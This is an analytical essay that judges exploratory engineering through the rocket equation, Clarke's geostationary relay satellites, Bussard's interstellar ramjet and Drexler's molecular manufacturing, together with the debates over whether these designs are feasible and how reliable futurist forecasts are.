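A rocket that throws out 1 per cent of its mass therefore gains about 1 per cent of its exhaust speed. The rocket is now lighter, so the next 1 per cent takes slightly less propellant and brings the same gain. Adding up these gains, from the full mass m0 at the start to the mass m1 that remains when the propellant has gone, gives the rocket equation:

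Δv = v_e ln(m0/m1)

Here Δv is the total gain in speed, ln is the natural logarithm, and m0/m1 is the mass ratio. Each doubling of the mass ratio adds the same amount of speed, about 0.69 times the exhaust speed. Doubling the speed gain therefore requires squaring the mass ratio. In empty space, the rocket's size and burn rate make no difference.

Everything else depends on the exhaust speed, and Tsiolkovsky calculated an upper limit for it from measurements chemists had already made. Hydrogen and oxygen release 3,825 kilocalories when they combine to form a kilogram of water. If all that energy went into motion, the water vapour would leave the rocket at 5,700 metres a second. A rocket whose propellant weighed three times as much as the rest of it would then reach about 7.9 kilometres a second, almost enough to orbit the Earth. With six times as much, it would reach about 11 kilometres a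 second, almost enough to escape the Earth's gravity.

### What it takes to reach orbit

A rocket leaving the ground also has to hold up its own weight. Tsiolkovsky showed that a rocket climbing straight up keeps only the fraction 1 − g/p of the speed it would have gained in empty space, where p is the acceleration from its engine and g is that of gravity. If the engine pushes with twice the rocket's weight, the rocket loses half that speed. If it pushes with exactly the rocket's weight, the rocket hangs motionless for a few minutes and then falls.

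Engineers now allow about 9.4 kilometres a second for a low orbit, of which 7.8 is the speed of the orbit itself and most of the rest makes up for gravity and air resistance. Some heat always escapes with the exhaust, so a good hydrogen engine reaches about 4.4 kilometres a second and not 5.7. The mass ratio is then

m0/m1 = e^(9.4/4.4) ≈ 8.5

The same calculation for other exhaust speeds shows why the choice of propellant matters so much:

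| Propellant | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Mass ratio for orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen and oxygen, Tsiolkovsky's upper limit | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Hydrogen and oxygen, good modern engine | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| Smokeless powder with a good nozzle | 2.4 | 50 |
| Black powder | 0.8 | 127,000 |

A black-powder rocket would have to weigh 127,000 tonnes at launch, more than the largest aircraft carrier, to put one tonne into orbit, including the rocket's empty casing. Smokeless powder is a poor propellant for reaching orbit, but not an absurd one. In 1961 Scout, an American rocket that burned only solid propellant, put a satellite into orbit by using four stages and dropping each when it was empty. Even a mass ratio of 8.5 is difficult for a single-stage rocket, because propellant makes up 88 per cent of the launch weight, leaving 12 per cent for the tanks, engines and cargo.

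Tsiolkovsky suggested cooling a rocket engine with circulating liquid metal, lining it with carbon or tungsten, and steering with spinning discs and a plate in the exhaust. He did not claim to have designed a working rocket, and thought the problem needed a thousand times more work than he had given it. Some of his remarks were wrong, such as a report he repeated that iron becomes dozens of times stronger in liquid air, and his speculation that undiscovered light elements would release incomparably more energy than known ones. But he left these elements out of his calculations, writing that "for the time being we cannot count on more than 5700 m/sec", and his analysis lasted in large part because of this restraint.

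The analysis did little to bring spaceflight closer. Decades passed before anyone translated the paper, and a biography by EBSCO records little reaction to it at the time. The first rocket to reach space, a German V-2, flew 41 years after the paper appeared.

### Goddard's budget and Bush's doubts

The American physicist Robert Goddard derived much of the same theory independently, but he also built rockets. In 1917 the Smithsonian Institution gave him $5,000. He built powder rockets with steel chambers and tapered nozzles and measured exhaust speeds of about 2.4 kilometres a second, several times those of ordinary rockets. In March 1926, on a farm in Massachusetts, he launched the first liquid-propellant rocket, which rose about 12 metres. It burned petrol with liquid oxygen because liquid hydrogen was hard to obtain and handle.

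Goddard's 1926 rocket flight was unimpressive as a demonstration of spaceflight, and Tsiolkovsky's equation was a better guide to whether people could reach orbit. But the equation could not show whether an engine would burn steadily without melting, or how much of the chemical energy a real nozzle would turn into motion. Goddard was finding this out with what he could afford, and anyone building a larger rocket would need to know it.

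Knowledge of present difficulties can also make people too pessimistic. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that nobody knew how to build an accurate rocket that could carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles. He was confident nobody would build one for a very long time. The Soviet Union flew its R-7 missile farther than that in August 1957, less than twelve years later.

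Bush had good reasons for his doubts. To fly 3,000 miles, a warhead has to leave its rocket at nearly 6 kilometres a second, more than twice the best speed of a V-2. Atomic bombs weighed over four tonnes, while a V-2 carried about one. Nobody had a guidance system accurate enough to hit a city from another continent. By 1957, hydrogen bombs had made accuracy less important, which Bush could hardly have counted on. He was right about what engineers could build in 1945 but extended that judgement too far into the future.

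Clarke, a young British radar officer, had drawn a different conclusion from the same rocket ten months earlier. In *Peacetime Uses for V2* (1945), a letter to the magazine Wireless World, he proposed replacing the V-2's warhead with a one-ton rocket. He thought this upper stage could carry about 100 pounds of instruments to orbital speed. According to the rocket equation, the best exhaust speeds of the time would have left about 165 pounds for the stage's tanks, engine and controls, even ignoring gravity and air resistance, so the design was optimistic. But stacking one rocket on another was a sound way to overcome the V-2's limit, for Bush's missile as well as for satellites.

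### Clarke's three relay stations

At the end of the letter, Clarke mentioned a more distant possibility, which he developed that October in *Extra-Terrestrial Relays* (Clarke, 1945). The paper starts with the limited range of television. Long-distance radio signals bounce off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, but television signals pass through it, so a television station covered an area only about a hundred miles across. Linking stations over land required repeaters every fifty miles or less, and no such chain could cross an ocean.

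His solution was to put the repeaters in an orbit where they would seem to stand still. A satellite moves more slowly the farther it is from the Earth, so at some distance it goes round exactly as fast as the planet turns. On a circular orbit of radius r, gravity supplies just the pull needed to keep the satellite turning:

GM/r² = 4π²r/T²

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Earth and T is the time for one circuit. Solving for r gives

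r = (GMT²/4π²)^(1/3)

With GM = 3.986 × 10¹⁴ m³/s² and T = 86,164 seconds, the time the Earth takes to turn once relative to the stars, r is about 42,160 kilometres. Clarke gave 42,000. The satellite is then nearly 35,800 kilometres above the equator, and an aerial on the ground can point at it permanently.

Herman Potočnik, an engineer from the Austro-Hungarian army, had already proposed this orbit in a 1929 book that Clarke cited, according to History of Information. Clarke contributed the communications network. He placed one station over Africa and Europe, another over China and Oceania and another over the Americas, and linked them by radio or light beams. He slightly overstated the network's coverage when he called it complete, because a satellite over the equator has no line of sight to places beyond about 81 degrees of latitude.

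He also checked that the stations could work with little power. A simple aerial in orbit would need 94 kilowatts to meet the signal strength American regulators required for FM radio. An aerial that pointed all its power at the Earth would need only about 1.2 kilowatts, and with small dishes as receivers, 50 watts might be enough. By comparison, London's television service used about 3 kilowatts to reach homes within fifty miles. Solar energy could easily supply the stations. A mirror 50 metres in radius would collect over 10,000 kilowatts, and the station would be in shadow for at most 69 minutes a day, around the equinoxes.

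Clarke's design depended on radio waves passing between the ground and space, but he admitted that nobody had direct evidence that they could. He suggested testing this by putting instruments on surplus V-2s or listening for an echo from the Moon. American army engineers received such an echo in January 1946.

The American satellite Syncom 3, launched in August 1964, was the first to hold a fixed position over the equator, and it relayed television from the Tokyo Olympics across the Pacific. Its orbit, solar power and small transmitters matched Clarke's principle. The main difference was that Syncom 3 weighed about 40 kilograms and had no crew, whereas Clarke had imagined stations with living quarters and laboratories, supplied by regular rocket flights. As CBS News explains, he expected crews would need to replace worn-out vacuum tubes, because nobody had yet invented the transistor.

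Clarke looked past the limits of rocketry in 1945 but not those of electronics. This mistake made the project seem much larger and more expensive than it had to be. The idea was still sound, because if a crewed station could relay television, then television could be relayed from orbit, even if there was a cheaper way to do it.

Arthur C. Clarke's dates were less impressive than his design. In February 1945 he wrote that relay satellites were "perhaps half a century ahead", but Syncom 3 was launched 19 years later. By October he was more hopeful, partly because of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan in August. He wrote that atomic power had brought space travel half a century nearer and that atomic-powered rockets were probably less than twenty years away. The later estimate was quite close for satellites, but the rockets that launched them burned chemical fuel.

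### Bussard's ramjet

The rocket equation gives far higher mass ratios for travel between stars. Suppose a ship's exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, close to the best that fusing hydrogen could provide. The ship would need a mass ratio of about 240 to reach half the speed of light. To stop at its destination as well, it would need the square of that ratio, about 59,000.

In 1960 the American physicist Robert Bussard proposed a ship that would avoid the rocket equation by collecting its fuel on the way. Interstellar space contains thin hydrogen gas, very roughly one atom per cubic centimetre. The ship would gather this gas over a huge area, squeeze it into a reactor, fuse it into helium and expel the result backwards. *The Interstellar Ramjet at 60* (Jackson, 2020) recounts that Carl Sagan popularised the idea and Poul Anderson's novel *Tau Zero* made it famous. At a steady acceleration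 of 1 g, equal to gravity on Earth, the slowing of time near the speed of light would let a crew cross enormous distances within their lifetimes.

The size of the scoop depends on how much thrust the ship needs. Fusing hydrogen turns about 0.7 per cent of its mass into energy. A ship moving at close to the speed of light sweeps up about 5 × 10⁻⁷ kilograms of hydrogen a second through each square kilometre of scoop, and fusing it all releases some 320 million watts. Dividing this power by the ship's speed gives a thrust of about one newton per square kilometre, roughly the weight of an apple. *Crafting the Bussard Ramjet* (2021) explains that the Austrian physicist Peter Schattschneider started to check the design as research for a novel. In a later essay, he considers a fairly small starship of 1,100 tonnes. To accelerate at 1 g, it needs about 11 million newtons of thrust, and therefore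 a scoop some 1,800 kilometres in radius.

Fishback's undergraduate thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Relativistic Interstellar Space Flight* (1968), cites Bussard's own form of this limit. In gas of ordinary density, the ship can have no more than about 10⁻⁸ grams of mass per square centimetre of scoop. Writing paper has about a million times that mass per square centimetre. No solid funnel could be so light, so the scoop had to be a magnetic field.

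### Reaction rate, drag and magnets

The fusion step is too slow. Most interstellar hydrogen is ordinary hydrogen, with a single proton as its nucleus. When two protons meet, one has to turn into a neutron for them to stay together, and this almost never happens in time. In the core of the Sun, a typical proton takes billions of years to fuse. The Sun shines anyway because it has so many protons, but gas would pass through a ship's reactor in a moment. Interstellar Research Group's *The Interstellar Ramjet* reports a calculation by the physicist Daniel Whitmire that a reactor relying on this reaction would have to be about 1,000 kilometres long.

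In 1975 Whitmire proposed a way round this. The ship would carry carbon, which helps protons fuse through a series of faster reactions and comes out unchanged. At the temperatures he considered, Jackson says, this is 10¹⁸ times faster and shrinks the reactor to tens of metres. It is unclear how the ship would recover its carbon from the gas rushing through.

Hot gas also loses energy as radiation when its charged particles change speed. According to Centauri Dreams, Thomas Heppenheimer found in 1978 that these losses would far exceed the power from fusion and concluded that the design could not work. Jackson objects that Heppenheimer did not mention Whitmire's faster reaction or Fishback's earlier treatment of radiation. The objection is fair, but Fishback had already warned that the radiation might carry away more energy than the reaction released, and he avoided the problem by assuming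 a perfect reactor.

At half the speed of light, each kilogram of hydrogen hits the ship with about twenty times as much energy of motion as fusion can add. If the ship stops the gas to burn it, getting the gas moving again takes far more energy than fusion releases. To keep drag low, the ship must therefore let the gas keep nearly all its motion as it passes through the scoop and the reactor. A simple balance of energy and momentum shows that losing even 4 per cent of the gas's energy of motion as heat or radiation would cancel the thrust. Designers of molecular machines can add a large margin to cover what they don't know, but designers of this ship have almost no room for one.

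The magnetic scoop can also push gas away. Protons spiral along the lines of a magnetic field, and as the field gets stronger, more of their forward motion turns into circling, until they stop and bounce back, which slows the ship. Fishback found that a field could guide most of them into the reactor if it strengthened very gradually, and he included the drag from the rest in his equations. Jackson complains that later critics of the ramjet seemed not to know this.

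But a field that strengthens gradually has to be very long. For the 1,100-tonne ship, Schattschneider makes the funnel about 160 million kilometres long, which is more than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Reducing the scoop's radius to 18 kilometres shortens the coils to 16,000 kilometres, but the trip to the nearest star then takes almost 300 years. Schattschneider and Jackson published a similar joint analysis in *Acta Astronautica*. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien civilisations, adds that a structure this large would make a ramjet easier to notice, though it gives the funnel's length as its width.

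Faster protons also need a stronger magnetic field to steer them, and a stronger field pushes harder on the coils that produce it, which can burst them. High-strength steel supports able to hold the coils together at 74 per cent of the speed of light would weigh 1,100 tonnes, the whole allowance for the ship. Graphene, the strongest material known, would let the ship hold 1 g for about three years and ten light years, after which its acceleration would fall quickly.

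Bussard anticipated some of this. He described the difficulty of fusing ordinary hydrogen, mentioned radiation losses and suggested a magnetic collector. Momentum, relativity and the energy released by fusion were well established, but the amount of energy a reaction releases does not determine how quickly it releases it. His design went beyond known engineering science in assuming a reactor that could burn ordinary hydrogen as it flowed through and turn nearly all the energy into thrust. In 1960 nobody had got useful power from a fusion reactor, and physicists already knew that ordinary hydrogen fuses more slowly than any other fuel he could have chosen. Tsiolkovsky also assumed an engine that did not exist, but people could already burn hydrogen and oxygen, and chemists had measured the heat released.

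Experts still disagree about how firmly the ramjet has been ruled out. In *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017), the astronomer Ian Crawford reports a consensus that the original design is probably not realistic for rapid interstellar flight. Jackson holds that basic physics allows it and that the obstacle is engineering. Defenders have also proposed variants, such as a ship that scoops up hydrogen only to throw it backwards as propellant and gets its energy from antimatter on board or a laser at home. These might work, but they give up the main attraction of Bussard's idea, that the ship could collect both its fuel and its propellant along the way.

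### Which successes people remember

These three cases, two of them successes, cannot be used to estimate how often such analyses succeed. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), which uses Tsiolkovsky and Clarke as evidence for exploratory engineering, acknowledges that its examples were "selected to illustrate our point". Selection can greatly distort the apparent success rate. In an example with invented numbers, 20 of 200 bold designs work, and historians remember 15 of those but only 5 of the 180 failures. A reader of the histories would conclude that three-quarters of bold designs succeed, when only one in ten does. The ramjet is unusual among failures because novels kept it famous.

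People also select within a single author's work. Clarke's letter and article of 1945 contain many claims besides the one that made them famous:

| Clarke's claim in 1945 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A satellite 42,000 km from the Earth's centre keeps pace with its rotation | Correct |
| Three stations can serve the whole globe | Correct except near the poles |
| An instrument satellite will probably come within five or ten years | Sputnik flew after twelve |
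| Relay satellites are perhaps half a century away | Syncom 3 flew after 19 years |
| Crews will live on the relay stations | Relay satellites fly without crews |
| Atomic-powered rockets will probably come in less than twenty years | None flew in that time |
| Long-distance relay chains on the ground are hardly worth much effort | Companies built them and used them for decades |

Clarke's orbital mechanics was right, but his forecasts of what people would build, and when, were much less reliable. The atomic rocket failed for much the same reason as the ramjet. Clarke expected atomic power to raise exhaust speeds about a thousandfold. Uranium contains enough energy for that, but he did not account for the need to keep the engine from melting. The nuclear rocket engines that Americans tested on the ground in the 1960s reached roughly twice the exhaust speed of chemical engines.

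A fairer way to judge futurists is to score all their predictions. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to do this for Clarke and two other science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein. Arb gathered several hundred predictions from the writers' non-fiction and graded them for accuracy and difficulty. Karnofsky thought the overall record was respectable. But the software engineer Dan Luu, who reviewed predictions by Ray Kurzweil and other well-known futurists that year, found that few had come true, and he thought Karnofsky's verdict depended on lenient grading. Grading is difficult because a vague prediction can count as a hit or a miss depending on how the grader reads it.

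These scores are weak evidence about engineering analyses. Most of the items are predictions of when something will happen, whereas engineering analyses are only about whether it is feasible, so a scorer who counts every unbuilt machine as a miss will judge them too harshly. A fair test could start with every design published over twenty years in a journal such as *Astronautica Acta*, where Bussard and Fishback published. Physicists could check each design for steps that nobody had measured or demonstrated at the time. Later calculations and experiments could then show whether the designs without such steps held up better than the rest.

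## Molecular manufacturing: a detailed design and a long dispute

Drexler's *Nanosystems* may be the most detailed published design for an unbuilt technology. More than thirty years after its publication, nobody has built its main machines or shown that they are impossible. The book describes molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build products molecule by molecule. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid, where heat knocks them together at random and some react. Drexler's machines would instead hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, so that it had little chance to react anywhere else. He called this mechanosynthesis. The machines and most of their products would be made of diamondoid, a family of stiff materials built like diamond from a tight network of carbon atoms.

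Drexler opened the book with a list of what such machines could do, which the charitable funder Open Philanthropy reproduced in a review of the subject in about 2015. The machines would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. Each would perform more than a million operations a second because of its small size. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler explained that moving parts a million times smaller work a million times as often, because they have only a millionth as far to go.

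### A computer made of sliding rods

Drexler's mechanical computer illustrates his method because he derived its speed, power use and error rate from the physics of its parts. The parts are rods a few atoms thick, with small knobs along them, that slide in channels and cross one another. When the machine pulls on a rod, it slides about a nanometre unless a knob on a crossing rod blocks it. A rod that slides stands for 1, and one that stays put stands for 0. Since the position of one rod determines whether others can move, a large enough set of rods can do any calculation that an electronic processor can.

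He did not follow every atom. He treated each rod as a smooth elastic bar and used atom-by-atom calculations to check how stiff such bars would be. The main danger was heat, which keeps every part of a machine jiggling. If a rod jiggles too far, it may slip past a knob that ought to stop it, and a 0 becomes a 1. The typical size of the jiggle is

σ = √(k_B T/k_s)

where k_B T, the typical energy of thermal motion, is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and k_s is the stiffness with which the machine holds the rod. A stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a jiggle of about 0.02 nanometres. Larger displacements quickly become rare, and one seven times the typical size happens only about once in a trillion tries. With these figures, the knobs would have to tolerate an error of 0.14 nanometres.

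Drexler designed for an error rate of one in a trillion operations. At that rate, a computer with a million gates, each working a billion times a second, would make about a thousand errors a second. Merkle (1991), in *Reliability of nanocomputers*, a message to an internet discussion group, answered that the figure was only a design target and that larger parts would do much better. If every part is twice as big in each dimension, it is also twice as stiff, and its typical jiggle shrinks by a factor of 1.4. Even if the permitted error stays at 0.14 nanometres, the error rate falls to about one in 10²³, and the same computer makes a mistake every two or three years. The parts take up eight times the volume, which is a small increase for that much added reliability by the standards of ordinary engineering.

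Drexler also considered errors and damage from other causes, including quantum effects, misplaced molecules, light, radiation, and bonds that break through heat or strain. According to Nanowerk (2013), a news site for the field, he usually requires an energy barrier of more than 50 k_B T to prevent unwanted changes. At 50 k_B T, each thermal fluctuation has a chance of about e⁻⁵⁰, or 2 × 10⁻²², of crossing the barrier. With about 10¹³ fluctuations a second, one vulnerable spot fails about once in 16 years. A machine with a million such spots would have a failure about every nine minutes, but raising the barrier to 60 k_B T would lengthen the interval to about four months.

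According to Freitas's book *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, such a computer with a million gates would fit in a cube about 400 nanometres wide and use about 60 nanowatts. At a billion instructions a second, it would execute about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ instructions per joule, in line with the 10¹⁶ on Drexler's list. A good processor of 1992 executed roughly ten million per joule.

The energy figure is the least secure, because each gate would lose only 0.013 zeptojoules (a zeptojoule is 10⁻²¹ joules) per cycle. A logic operation that erases information must lose at least about 3 zeptojoules at body temperature. Drexler's gates could lose less because they would keep the information and return most of the energy to the drive. But this requires extremely low friction, which is hard to calculate for rods sliding at a billion cycles a second. If Drexler underestimated the total loss by a factor of a thousand,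 his computer would still be about a million times more efficient than the processors of 1992, though its designers would have to spread it out to keep it cool. There is therefore far more support for the claim that mechanical computers could be very efficient than for the figure of 10¹⁶.

Some evidence suggests that friction can be very low. Drexler reduced it partly through geometry. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* shows his 206-atom bearing, which has a shaft with sixfold symmetry inside a ring with fourteenfold symmetry. The bumps on the shaft never line up with all the hollows in the ring at once, so the shaft turns easily. *Evaluating the friction of rotary joints in molecular machines* (2017) used simulations to estimate the drag on a different joint, which turns on single carbon-based bonds in a diamondoid housing. At a billion turns a second, that drag would dissipate less than a thousandth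 of a zeptojoule per turn.

Experimenters have also made real bearings. In 2000 John Cumings and Alex Zettl slid one carbon nanotube, a rolled-up sheet of carbon atoms, in and out of another with very little friction. Hall (2000), in *Low-Friction Nanoscale Linear Bearings*, noted that a commentary published with their paper credited Drexler with foreseeing the technique. Zettl's group later mounted a gold rotor on nested nanotubes and turned it with electric voltages. These experiments showed that hard, dry sliding parts of molecular thickness work. However, the experimenters had to use nanotubes in the form in which they grew, and could not have made gears or knobbed rods in the same way.

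### A factory that makes its own weight in an hour

In Chapter 14 of *Nanosystems*, Drexler outlines an entire manufacturing system. Freitas and Merkle report that it would weigh about a kilogram and make a one-kilogram product, about 20 centimetres across, in about an hour. Wheels with pockets shaped to fit one kind of molecule would pick small organic molecules out of a solution and carry them into a sealed interior. There, conveyor-like mills, each repeating a single operation, would make blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Robotic arms would then join the blocks into larger ones. The system would have ten stages, each with larger and slower machines than the one before.

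The hour is a generous allowance. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) puts the book's robotic arm at four million atoms. If such an arm adds two atoms at a time, a million times a second, it places its own weight in atoms every two seconds. Arms making up only a hundredth of a factory's mass could assemble the whole factory's weight in under four minutes. Mills would do most of the molecular work in Drexler's design, but the calculation shows why he could accept slow or wasteful machinery and still promise an hour.

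Making diamondoid from hydrocarbons would release energy, because the process burns off the unwanted hydrogen. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives Drexler's figure as 17 megajoules per kilogram, less 1.7 for the more orderly arrangement of the atoms. A factory making a kilogram an hour would release the remaining 15 megajoules at a rate of just over 4 kilowatts. It could use some of this energy to run itself but would have to get rid of the rest.

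A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and a single arm would need about 800 billion years to place them. The design therefore depends on machines that make more machines. Growing from one arm to a kilogram takes about 64 doublings. Drexler thought production systems could double themselves in under 10⁴ seconds, so the growth could take about a week. But the first arm would itself need millions of correctly placed atoms, and no machine would exist to place them.

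### Smalley's fat and sticky fingers

The best-known objections came from Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering hollow balls of carbon atoms called buckyballs. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that atoms near a reaction affect one another, so a machine would have to control about ten of them at once, each with its own finger. The fingers are also made of atoms, so there would not be room for them all. He called this the problem of fat fingers. He also argued that the fingers would be sticky, because an atom that had bonded to one would not come off when the machine tried to release it.

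Drexler replied, as Rintamaki recounts, that nobody had proposed ten fingers. A tip with about three atoms at its working end could be enough, because the rest of the workpiece holds its own atoms in place, as any solid does. As for stickiness, a molecule leaves the tool if it bonds more strongly to the workpiece, and Drexler could cite experimenters who had already picked up atoms and put them down. In 1999 Wilson Ho and H. J. Lee used the tip of a microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule, carry it to an iron atom and release it there, and the two bonded. They worked at 13 degrees above absolute zero and used an electric current to release the molecule. In 2003 a Japanese group, working at 78 degrees above absolute zero, used mechanical force alone to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back.

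By then Smalley had changed his argument. In a 2003 exchange with Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News*, he accepted that enzymes carry out precise chemistry but asked where a molecular factory would get them. Enzymes need water, and he thought a machine limited to water-based chemistry could never make steel or a silicon crystal. A machine that worked without water, he argued, would have to rely on a large area of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". *Small, but Determined* (Mody, 2004), an essay on how people argue about nanotechnology, quotes Smalley telling Drexler that "simple mechanical motion along a few degrees of freedom" could not produce precise reactions.

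Drexler answered that molecular manufacturing was a systems-engineering goal, which a "collection of uncoordinated science projects" would not achieve. This was a reasonable plan for organising a programme, but in this answer he did not tell Smalley which reaction would make which bond.

Rintamaki thinks Drexler won, but nobody Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that the exchange had settled whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Smalley's argument about fingers was too strong, because a machine that reliably placed even one atom would refute it, and the Japanese group had placed several. His later objection is harder to dismiss. A machine making diamondoid parts would need a set of dependable reactions, including ones for corners, edges and awkward gaps, whereas the silicon experiment involved one kind of atom on one kind of surface.

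### Jones and the machinery of living cells

Drexler had argued since the 1980s that living cells prove molecular machines can work. Ribosomes, for example, build proteins according to genetic instructions. The physicist Richard Jones accepted that cells prove something but denied that they support Drexler's kind of machine. He made his case at a debate in Nottingham, recorded in Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*.

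A cell's machines are floppy and sit in water, whose molecules hit them constantly from all sides. Such a machine moves according to the Langevin equation,

m dv/dt = F − γv + R(t)

where m is its mass, v its speed and F any steady force on it. The term γv is the drag of the water, and R(t) is the random force of the collisions. For something as small as a protein, drag and collisions overwhelm inertia, the tendency to keep moving that makes a flywheel useful. Jones pointed out that cells exploit this battering. Muscle proteins change shape because water molecules hit them, and complicated structures assemble themselves because their parts keep colliding until the right surfaces stick. ATP synthase, a rotary machine that makes the cell's fuel, converts energy with an efficiency of over 95 per cent. Drexler's designers, by contrast, try to suppress random motion with stiff materials.

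John Storrs Hall, who worked on design software for molecular machines, drew the opposite lesson. He pointed out that cats and dogs do not have wheels, but bacteria have propellers and ATP synthase has a rotating shaft. Evolution produced rotary machinery only at the molecular scale, which he took as a sign that this scale suits mechanical engineering. The comparison is suggestive, but a shaft that works in water with the help of random molecular collisions is poor evidence about a dry one that runs a thousand times faster.

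David Forrest, president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a small organisation that promoted the field, gave a better answer. Drexler's factory takes molecules out of the liquid and carries them into an interior where machines control their positions. Without water, the machines avoid its drag and random impacts. Heat still shakes the solid parts, but Drexler had calculated by how much. Jones agreed that his point applied to wet, warm surroundings, not to all small machines. His argument therefore weakens what seemed to be evidence from cells in favour of stiff machines, but it does not show that such machines would fail.

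Jones also raised an objection that applies directly to the dry interior. If a stray molecule gets between two moving surfaces, the motion can break bonds and leave highly reactive fragments, which then react with whatever is nearby. The machinery is meant to drive chemical reactions by mechanical force, and the same force would drive unwanted reactions if contaminants got in. Jones could imagine the machines working in a very good vacuum at three degrees above absolute zero, but not easily in contact with the outside world. Forrest conceded that nobody at the time could keep such a system clean. He expected the problem to go away once people could build with atomic precision, but the first factory would have to be built without that ability.

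The debate also showed how much depended on simulation. The physicist Peter Feibelman complained that the formulas used to simulate forces between atoms were typically terrible and that nobody could trust one without checking it against experiments. Hall said this was "pretty true", and that he would not trust his life to the better formula he was working on until experiments had confirmed it. Most of the simulations also started with perfect surfaces, so they could not reveal the trouble Jones expected from dirty ones.

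### A synthesis or a refutation

Chemists and Drexler disagreed about what each side had to produce. At Nottingham, Trevor Rayment asked whether there was any known chemistry for building something atom by atom. Hall answered that the best available was a paper by Damian Allis and Drexler that calculated the energies involved in transferring carbon to a surface, and he called it preliminary. Rayment wanted what chemists normally count as a result, a procedure that someone has carried out. Drexler had published several hundred pages of analysis and wanted critics to find the mistake in it.

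Mody attributes the difference to attitudes to time. Physicists and chemists mostly work with the materials and instruments they have, whereas nanotechnologists do much of their work in an imagined future, using simulations. Drexler had made a similar point. He wrote that scientists learn to focus on ideas "that can be tested with available apparatus", which keeps them from wandering into fantasy, and that engineers rarely discuss developments that depend on future abilities. Exploratory engineering therefore falls to neither group.

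A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2006 at the request of Congress. According to Open Philanthropy, it gave the subject four pages. The committee also found Drexler's work hard to evaluate, because its questions lay outside both conventional science and conventional engineering. It identified no specific error in his calculations, but did not accept them as a basis for prediction. It wrote that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments that would connect the abstract designs to the laboratory.

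Supporters have sometimes made the review sound like approval. Nanowerk's 2013 summary mentions it in the same sentence that calls Drexler's analysis conservative and credits it with showing that fast molecular manufacturing can be done. The committee had declined to draw that conclusion. Its finding no error in four pages of discussion is weak evidence that there is none, and Drexler calculated his factory's performance from the four quantities the committee considered unpredictable.

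Britain's Royal Society had been more dismissive in 2004, reporting that it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. Open Philanthropy found that the society had consulted little on the subject and seemed to have a different proposal in mind. Drexler's popular 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*, described tiny mobile assemblers that could build almost anything, while *Nanosystems* proposed machines fixed in place in a factory, working with a limited range of materials. Much of the public argument was about the earlier, less careful version.

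Phoenix, who supported the idea of a nanofactory, wrote in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that earlier proposals, including Drexler's, were not detailed enough for anyone to estimate their practical difficulty. An argument that a factory is possible may not need that detail, but a funding agency would need it before deciding whether to pay for one.

### Where the money went

In 2000 the American government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, using the word that Drexler had made popular. The money went almost entirely to nanoscale chemistry and materials research, typically on nanotubes, fine particles and new coatings. Sunscreens containing such particles were in the shops by 2005. Rintamaki adds that a 2007 plan for developing molecular machine systems, which Drexler helped produce, did not get funding.

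Public fear contributed. Drexler's 1986 book had described "grey goo", a hypothetical swarm of self-copying machines that consumes the living world. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about self-copying machines in *Wired* in 2000, and Smalley complained in 2003 that Drexler's ideas were frightening children. Drexler has since said that such a swarm could arise only through deliberate design, but by then researchers who wanted nanotechnology to be respectable and well funded had good reason to keep their distance from him.

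The federal budget for 2015 gave the initiative more than $1.5 billion, while in 2013 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, had revenue of $814,135 and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194. In 2004, Freitas and Merkle found only one company, Zyvex, that openly pursued an assembler as a long-term goal. They called this astonishing given the possible payoff. The "product desert" on the way to an assembler makes it less surprising, as companies could instead sell nanotubes within a few years.

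Drexler told Open Philanthropy that progress was stalling because people did not agree on whether the goal was feasible or how to reach it. Jones mainly blamed the difficulty of the science, though he admitted that ambitious and uncertain projects had trouble getting grants. He estimated that about $150 million over ten years, roughly 1 per cent of the initiative's budget at its 2015 level, would significantly enlarge the field. Because nobody has spent that money, the slow progress since 1992 is only weak evidence against Drexler's physics.

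### Hanson's criticism and the question of dates

Robin Hanson criticised Drexler from a friendlier position. In his 2013 post on Overcoming Bias, he called Drexler one of his heroes, thought little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong, and accepted that physics allows molecular manufacturing. But he objected that one can infer little from this about how soon people will have it. A wide range of intermediate abilities lies between present technology and Drexler's factories, and the physics of the factories does not determine how quickly people will develop those abilities. Drexler's conclusions would be consistent with technology growing at its current rate for another few centuries before reaching the limits he described, or growing ten times more slowly for millennia.

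Hanson thought Drexler nevertheless wrote in his 2013 book *Radical Abundance* as though the technology might arrive soon and suddenly. The only argument Hanson could find for this was that a finished molecular factory would work quickly. He compared it to arguing that the first industrial nation could have conquered the world because jet aircraft can circle the world in a day or two.

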